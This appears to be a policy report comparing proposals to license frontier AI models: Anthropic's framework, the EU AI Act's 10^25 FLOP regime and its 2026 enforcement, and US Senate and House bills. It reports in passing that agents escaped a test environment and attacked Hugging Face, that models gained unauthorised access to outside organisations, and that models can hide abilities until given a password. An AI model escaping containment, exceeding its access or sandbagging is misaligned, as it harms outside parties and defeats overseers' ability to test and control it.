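| Who is covered | Anyone planning a run above 10^26 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
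| Before training | The agency must authorise the run | No permission needed |
| Testing | The developer tests and the agency repeats a sample | The developer tests and an independent evaluator gives its own assessment |
| Before release | The agency must certify the model | No permission needed |
| Grounds for stopping a release | Failure to meet any requirement | One of four listed violations |

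Two of the four violations concern the evaluator. One is a lack of independence or qualifications, and the other is too little time or access. A third is failing to complete and publish the required reports. Only the fourth concerns danger itself, and it applies when either the developer or the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could respond to a violation by fining the developer, forbidding it to deploy further models until it corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, restricting a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests several limits on this power that lawmakers could adopt. One would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, and another would make it ask a court for each remedy.

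With those limits, the agency would depend almost entirely on the evaluator's judgement. Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. The framework requires developers to engage an evaluator regularly and publish risk reports at least every six months, but it does not require an outside evaluation before each release, so its timing is looser than the comparison with aircraft implies. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale before anyone had grounds to block it. It could also be in use inside the company, since the remedies apply mainly to deployment, although the risk reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones.

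The US government used a power of this kind within days of the essay, but without any such framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). That month the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A developer facing such a scheme cannot know in advance what it has to prove. Amodei's essay proposes safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and the June events are a fair reason to write them into law.

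Americans for Responsible Innovation also complains that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The fourth violation Anthropic proposes comes close to such a requirement, but it is one of several options the company offers lawmakers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding bills in American states had stalled by June 2026, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law.

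### Who gains from a licence

Critics have long suspected that licensing would protect the companies that ask for it. *Certified Safe* quotes Neel Guha and colleagues, who warn that licensing could concentrate development in large organisations. This could happen even without lobbying. In other industries, frequent applicants tend to get faster decisions and need less evidence. Regulators' funding is also a concern. Of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products in 2024, $2.4 billion came from fees on the companies it regulates.

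Supporters answer that very few small companies can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the government subsidise the cost of compliance for those that can. *Certified Safe* considers the problem easy to solve. That seems too optimistic, because a subsidy does not shorten the wait for approval, and a new company with one model has little else to sell in the meantime. Anthropic's revenue and spending test would exempt such a company but, like any entity threshold, would miss a dangerous model from a small developer.

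Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, object more specifically that licensing could stop them from doing so. Responding to the licensing proposals in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that nobody can guarantee a general model will never do harm, because it can serve almost any purpose. He wrote that a rule requiring such a guarantee would in effect end open release and leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments. He preferred to regulate what people do with models.

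The procedure in *Certified Safe* supports part of Howard's argument. The company must test its model with every technique that will be available to users. For published weights this includes fine-tuning, which can cheaply remove safety training. An open model could therefore pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability, whereas a closed model could have the ability and still pass if its safeguards were good. Supporters of licensing would call this the right result, since nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Howard would regulate use instead, which depends on the authorities finding misuse in time. That may work for fraud, but it is weak protection against a biological weapon. Which approach is better depends on how many open models above the threshold would have such an ability, and on how much outside researchers and defenders would lose without those models.

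*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary, argues against requiring approval before release, partly on constitutional grounds related to speech. It favours voluntary testing, shared information and early access for the people who protect computer systems. A licence could allow early access by permitting a narrow first use. Voluntary testing is harder to reconcile with licensing, because a developer can decline the test or ignore the result.

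### Whether an agency could judge the evidence

A licensing agency would need staff who can tell a good experiment from a bad one, but only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with about 15% of Americans overall. The FAA, by comparison, employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to certify aircraft. *Certified Safe* counters that an AI agency would handle few applications at once, could hire academics as consultants, and would learn things from past applications that no single company knows.

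The expectation of few applications looks doubtful. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, companies will release about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. If each application took a year from the first consultation to the certificate, the agency would have about 34 open at any time, each with its own board. *Certified Safe* also suggests borrowing automated tests from trusted developers, which would mean the agency needs fewer staff but depends on the companies it judges.

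In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from regulators' lack of expertise. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They therefore recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, build up their own staff urgently and make the rules more specific over time. This approach is realistic about what a new agency could do, but it is less suited to licensing. An applicant with only a principle to satisfy cannot tell what evidence will be enough, and the agency will find a refusal hard to defend.

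A scheme with deadlines can also fail if the evaluator has too few staff to meet them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it lacked the staff to finish an evaluation by the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could.

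More staff would not help if the tests cannot support a decision. *Certified Safe* favours approval but lists two problems that could defeat the scheme unless much more research is done: writing requirements that are together enough to ensure safety, and showing that a model meets each one. Regulators may plan only for harms they have already seen. Safeguards that each pass a test may still fail together. A developer might also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities until it receives a password.

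Supporters reply that requiring approval would produce better tests, as it did for drugs. The history only partly supports this. The first laboratory to test Massengill's medicine for toxicity found the poison, so the 1938 law made companies use a kind of test that already existed. An AI agency would require tests that have not been invented yet, and would have to decide applications in the meantime. *Certified Safe* places the burden of proof on the developer, so a model could not be released if the evidence was inconclusive. Anthropic's framework lets a model stay on the market unless an assessment finds a significant risk, so inconclusive evidence would not be enough to remove it.

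## The EU AI Act: notification and inspection above 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the largest regime in force that uses training compute to decide which models to oversee. Under the Act, a developer can train a model of any size without permission, but must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and meet safety duties for it. The Commission's AI Office can then inspect the model, and the Commission can have it taken off the European market.

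### From the threshold to the duties

The strictest rules for developers apply to general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) that pose "systemic risk". The Commission's examples of such risk include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

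Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must change this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

*Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the test, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition usually applies first. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, which say that training takes so much planning that a developer should know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. On 10,000 A100 chips at full rated speed, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run from the first section would pass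 10^25 after about 37 days. The developer would know this from its plan, so the two weeks would start before the run did, though the developer could still start training the same day.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The developer bears the burden of proof. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the argument must be based on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, it rejects the argument and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

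The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026. This lets it reach a distilled model, or one that owes its abilities to heavy post-training. But someone has to notice the model first, because its developer may have had no reason to report it. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

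*Article 55* then requires the developer of a classified model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises the fourth duty, which is to ensure adequate cybersecurity. A training licence might impose much the same duties, but under the Act no official checks the developer's preparations before the run begins.

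### Counting the operations

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Its recital counts post-training and synthetic data generation towards that total, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines do the same. If a developer uses 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^23 to generate synthetic training data, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The model would fall below the threshold if only pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler proposed.

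The guidelines accept estimates based on the model's design, as in the formula C ≈ 6ND, or on the hardware. For a hardware estimate, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The hardware method is useful when post-training makes up much of the computation, since the simple formula leaves post-training out.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's finished model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit is a third of the legal threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

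Fine-tuning takes so little compute that most companies adapting someone else's model will stay far below these thresholds. This spares many small businesses, but it also means that someone can strip the safety training from a downloaded model without becoming responsible for the result under this rule.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has powers of increasing severity. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) expects the Commission to use them roughly in the order below, with fines available at every stage.

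| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers about compliance | At any time, if it states a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or through appointed experts | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require fixes, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
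| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The fixed sum in the last row is the higher of the two limits for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but *Article 101* contains no such reduction. A developer that refuses to let inspectors in therefore risks as large a fine as one that breaks a safety duty. The Commission must hold a hearing before fining a developer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

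Under *Article 92*, the Commission may request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, of July 2026, extends this access considerably. Inspectors can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have all the access that the company's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what they do, which makes it harder for a company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

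On paper, the Commission has deeper access than many voluntary agreements give outside evaluators. But it has to tailor each request to a particular evaluation. An inspector with a list of questions and a deadline may see everything about one model and still miss a decision that staff make in a meeting the following month, which an embedded evaluator might be there to hear.

The rules also try to keep the experts independent. Before choosing them, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. Few people outside the companies have tested frontier models, and many of those who have did so under contract, so a ban might have left the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint. Experts must protect business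 secrets and maintain adequate information security. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The Commission has one power that comes close to refusing a licence. In urgent cases, it may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". An order requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Commission created it in rules that the Act had asked it to write about evaluations and fines. If the power stands, the Commission could block a release, but only if it knew enough about the model in time.

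### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires evaluation but does not require outsiders to carry it out, and a recital mentions both internal and independent external testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance with the Act, is more specific. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

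The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer began looking early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators able to assess frontier models as thin, and the Commission may want the same people for its own inspections.

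Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Christoph, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also lists Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the Code must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way. The Commission has told them to expect more questions, and it takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

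The Commission now treats outside testing as compulsory for the most capable models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called it an obligation of the AI Act in an interview in November. Companies that signed the Code promised something close to this. Meta could reply that the Act's article does not mention outsiders, and the Commission would have to argue that internal tests alone fall short of the state of the art.

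### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers in the table above. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission said in its official guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers would remain its first choice and that it would use formal powers where talking is not enough.

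The AI Office first used those powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Press reports often merged the two and said that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies about safety.

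Two incidents that summer made the questions about security more concrete. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

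In mid-October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), who relied on Euronews and had not confirmed its account, wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The word "investigating" may overstate how far the Commission had gone. On 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the first steps are always requests for information and that opening an investigation was also possible.

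By then Virkkunen had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, which Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* dates to 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

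The known formal steps up to early December 2026 are all requests for information. The Commission has not announced a fine, a restriction on any model or an evaluation under Article 92, so the deepest access in the Act remains untested. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases under its law on online platforms also produced no fines in their first year.

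### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a strict reading, a developer's duties would begin only when it offers the model in the EU, so an attack on a European company by an unreleased model would be a matter for criminal law or a civil suit.

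The Commission takes a broader view. Virkkunen said in October that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. A Commission official was narrower in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

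Parts of the text support the Commission's reading. Developers must notify it as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which makes little sense if the Act does not cover models in development. Article 55 also names development as a source of risk. The official's reading would have the awkward effect of making the duty to contain a model enforceable only once containment had failed. Until a court decides, a developer has an argument for refusing inspectors access to an unreleased model.

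The Act has a related gap for models that developers use only internally. Under its recitals, a developer's own use of a model can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. By this test, a model that only helps researchers in California design its successor would probably fall outside the Act, however much compute was used to train it.

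### How close this comes to a licence

Once a model is on sale in Europe, the Commission's powers are comparable to those of the agency in *Certified Safe*. The Commission can examine the model in as much depth, demand changes and remove it from the market. A licensing agency has to decide every application, but the Commission can choose which models to examine, which suits a regulator with few staff. Christoph calls the AI Office under-resourced and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

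The main difference is that an applicant for a licence has to wait if the regulator is slow or has doubts, while a developer under the AI Act can carry on until the Commission finds grounds to intervene. The Commission sent its specific questions about the summer's incidents almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and neither company needed its approval to train another model in that time. The Commission had enforcement powers for only part of that period, so later cases may move faster.

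A licence might not have prevented the attack. An authority could have made secure test environments a condition of training, but it would have had to recognise the weakness in OpenAI's environment before OpenAI did. It would at least have had a reason to ask about the environment. The Act also lets the Commission ask such questions in advance, as it did in its August requests, but the Commission has to decide to do so.

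Faster action would not close two of the gaps. The Commission's strongest remedies restrict access to the European market, so they have little effect on a developer that trains a model elsewhere and uses it only internally. Recalling a model, like revoking a licence, also cannot bring back weights that have been stolen or downloaded. For those risks the Act relies on developers to secure their models during training. Whether the Commission has the authority to check that they do so depends on when the Act begins to apply, which is unsettled.

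## Bills in Congress that would require federal permission

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Members of both parties have proposed such laws since 2023. The proposals differ on what the government could refuse, on what grounds, and at what stage.

### The reporting rule and the first licensing framework

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about the run, how they protected the weights, and what their adversarial tests had found. The department had no power to refuse permission. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

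In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that build advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, which would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The framework was a short statement of principles and did not specify what test results would justify refusing a licence.

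### S. 5616: a review before deployment

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), introduced in the Senate that December, was much more specific. Its sponsors were Mitt Romney, a Republican, and one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and accessible to users in the United States, if they were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run from the first section would not have needed review.

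The office would design a standard evaluation for covered models, and each developer would run it and send in the results. The evaluation would measure any increase over a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. A model that only repeated information available in a library would add little to that risk. Officials would judge the results against standard scoring rubrics and decide whether the developer's safeguards were sufficient. If the safeguards were insufficient, the office could prohibit deployment but would have to explain why.

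The bill gave the office 90 days to finish its review after accepting a developer's notice, and five more to announce the result. A developer that was refused could submit new material and get another review within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also had 90 days. If every step took the maximum time, a developer that reapplied immediately after a refusal would have waited 190 days in total for the second answer.

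These deadlines would help keep the workload manageable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, and reviewing each for 90 days would mean about eight open reviews at a time. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules, and each of eight named agencies had to lend it at least one employee. It could also choose which models to review, because the bill said that it "may" start a first review. But the office could prohibit a model only after completing a review, so if it fell behind, it might have had no grounds to stop a release.

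S. 5616 also left out the risks that worry Stix and colleagues most. It defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the office could not have stopped a company from using a model internally. It barred the office from requiring these evaluations to test for anything beyond the five listed threats. A model that might escape its developer's control could therefore have passed, as long as it was safe in those five respects.

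Some of the bill's provisions would have applied before deployment. The office would have issued standards for adversarial testing during training, and developers would have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards to protect their weights. The bill would also have required reporting of data centres able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 12 days. The bill had no chance of passing, because that Congress ended two weeks after Romney introduced it.

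### S. 2938: testing as a condition of release

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the Senate in September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but puts the Department of Energy in charge, giving it 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme. Every developer of a covered model would have to take part, and nobody could deploy such a model without complying.

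On request, a participating developer would have to provide any material the department needed, which might include the model's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. The definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department could ask questions before the model existed. These materials would give officials far more than black-box access and let them study how a model works. Handing over the weights would also create copies outside the company, which the department would have to protect from theft as well as the developer protects its own.

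The programme would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to break the model's safeguards, and arrange independent assessments where feasible. It would also cover more risks than S. 5616 did. The bill defines "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" (a system deceiving the people who design or operate it), and requires the department to report how likely such incidents are.

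S. 2938 does not let the department refuse a model because it is dangerous. Before releasing a model, a developer must take part in testing and supply what the department asks for, but the model does not have to pass. If the tests showed that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the department would report the risk and recommend ways to contain it, and the developer could still release the model. In practice, officials could delay a release by continuing to ask for material.

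The fine for failing to take part, or for deploying a model without complying, is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A month of fines might bankrupt a small developer. Christoph puts Alphabet's maximum fine under the EU AI Act at more than €9 billion. At the bill's minimum rate, Alphabet would take over 24 years to pay that much. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a higher fine on a large company.

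The bill leaves the question of licensing for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Anderljung and colleagues likewise argue that standards should come before licences, but this sequence leaves a period in which officials might know that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release.

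### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed a bill with much stronger controls. The bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced models, which could then resume only with federal permission.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks. The other is a system that could plan and complete an attack that destroys humanity or strips it of power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives a broader version of the first definition, which includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range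 of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

The difference matters because "match" could cover a model about as capable as a person. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary's wording might therefore ban a model already on sale. The wording Stan reports leaves more room but still needs a test for when a system outperforms people in "most" domains, and the result will depend on how the tester divides up human abilities.

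The bill also covers less capable systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described this part of the bill as a ban, but Stan says the sponsors' summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference could matter for current models, since researchers have already shown that a model can hide its abilities. If any deception were enough for a ban, the ban could cover systems well short of superintelligence.

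The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and would apply to advanced systems. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of the figure in the two Senate bills. The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run only has to notify the Commission under the EU's rules, but would have to wait under H.R. 10538. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 40 new models will cross 10^25 worldwide in 2027, so a pause lasting all year would affect many more than the few most capable models.

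Nobody can say how long the pause would last, because it would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. S. 5616 allowed a year for a single office to issue its regulations, and a new cabinet department could take longer. Slow recruitment or a dispute over the department's leadership would extend the pause for every developer. A president who opposed the law would have an incentive to staff the department quickly with people who shared that view and end the pause with weak rules.

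### When a developer would need permission

Press accounts of H.R. 10538 differ on which activities would need federal permission. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions federal approval only before deployment. Stan reports that a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) likewise describes a permit to work on such systems.

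According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would require authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and approval of those models before deployment. Roll Call also describes two stages, in which companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The bill therefore appears to require permission at both points, and accounts that mention only deployment leave out the earlier one.

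After the pause, the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run would need a charter and would have to submit its plan before training the model. It would need separate approval to release the model to the public. It is unclear whether the department would have to approve each plan. If it did, H.R. 10538 would be close to the training licence in *Certified Safe*. If a charter instead covered all of a company's runs, the department would be licensing developers, much as a financial regulator licenses banks, and the plan would only notify it of a run. This would require fewer decisions, but a chartered company could start a dangerous run before anyone had assessed it.

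The department's secretary would also have wide discretion over who needs permission. Wilkins reports that the secretary could define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold as technology changes. This fits Stan's figure if 10^25 is only the starting point. An adjustable threshold would let the department respond when better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous. S. 5616 would only have let the Commerce Secretary recommend a new definition to Congress, which might take years to act. But if the department can change the threshold, a developer that starts a run just below it could learn halfway through that it needs permission. A secretary could also raise the threshold to free favoured companies from supervision.

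According to Wilkins, developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Inspectors could then look for undeclared training runs as well as study the models a company had reported. The European Commission can demand comparable access to a model, but it must tailor each request to a particular evaluation. The secretary's inspection power would be so broad that it would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

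| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | H.R. 10538 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations or more, adjustable |
| Authority | Office in the Commerce Department | Department of Energy | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Before training | No permission needed | No permission needed, but the department can demand information | A charter, and a plan submitted to the department |
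| Before deployment | Evaluation and possible review | Participation in testing | Approval of the model |
| Grounds for stopping a release | Inadequate protection against five kinds of threat | Failure to cooperate | Breach of the bans, or failure to get approval |

The penalties in H.R. 10538 are far heavier than those in the other two bills. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Wilkins says the bill could ban employees from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected to a violation. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it unusable.

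The prison terms would apply to certain decision-makers and people outside the companies who violate the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer whose careful forecast turned out wrong might avoid prison. But forecasts of a model's abilities are unreliable, and prosecutors could treat an ambitious run as reckless in hindsight. Executives would thus have good reason to stay well below any level that might count as superintelligence, which is presumably part of the bill's purpose.

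### Arguments over the ban

Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar objects to leaving safety to voluntary commitments that each company bases on its own tolerance for risk, and says no other industry works this way. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, and can automate research that leads to more capable models.

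Some people who work at AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support shows that some people inside the laboratories are worried about the risk, but it is weaker evidence on whether a new department could run the scheme.

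The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Responding to this kind of criticism, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

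The compute threshold partly supports Casar's reply. Specialised biological models such as xTrimoPGLM use far fewer than 10^25 operations, so the pause would not affect them. ITIF's argument is stronger for general models, because a researcher who uses one to read papers, write code and plan experiments would have to wait for the next version. ITIF counts the benefits of those models, but its case against the ban does not estimate the chance of the catastrophe that the sponsors describe, and the sponsors do not estimate the harm a delay would do.

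The two sides also disagree about competition with China. Roll Call reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins", and that the United States was leading China by a lot. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. If the American lead is as large as Trump claims, a short pause would do less harm than he suggests. A pause of several years could let other countries catch up, and the bill sets no time limit.

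Even some groups that worry about superintelligence want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban. He called for "a more measured approach", and had earlier urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, also called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

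### Narrower proposals in the Senate

Another Senate bill, which opponents blocked on the floor in September 2026, would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before its release. That is half the time S. 5616 allowed for a review, and testers would have needed to have their evaluations ready before the model arrived. Early access amounts to a permission requirement only if officials can delay or stop the release after finding a problem.

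Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty of care for developers and a power to block releases, subject to court review. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty could address the complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. But courts usually apply it after someone has been harmed, when the company may have to pay damages. That is poor protection against a catastrophe that costs more than the company could pay.

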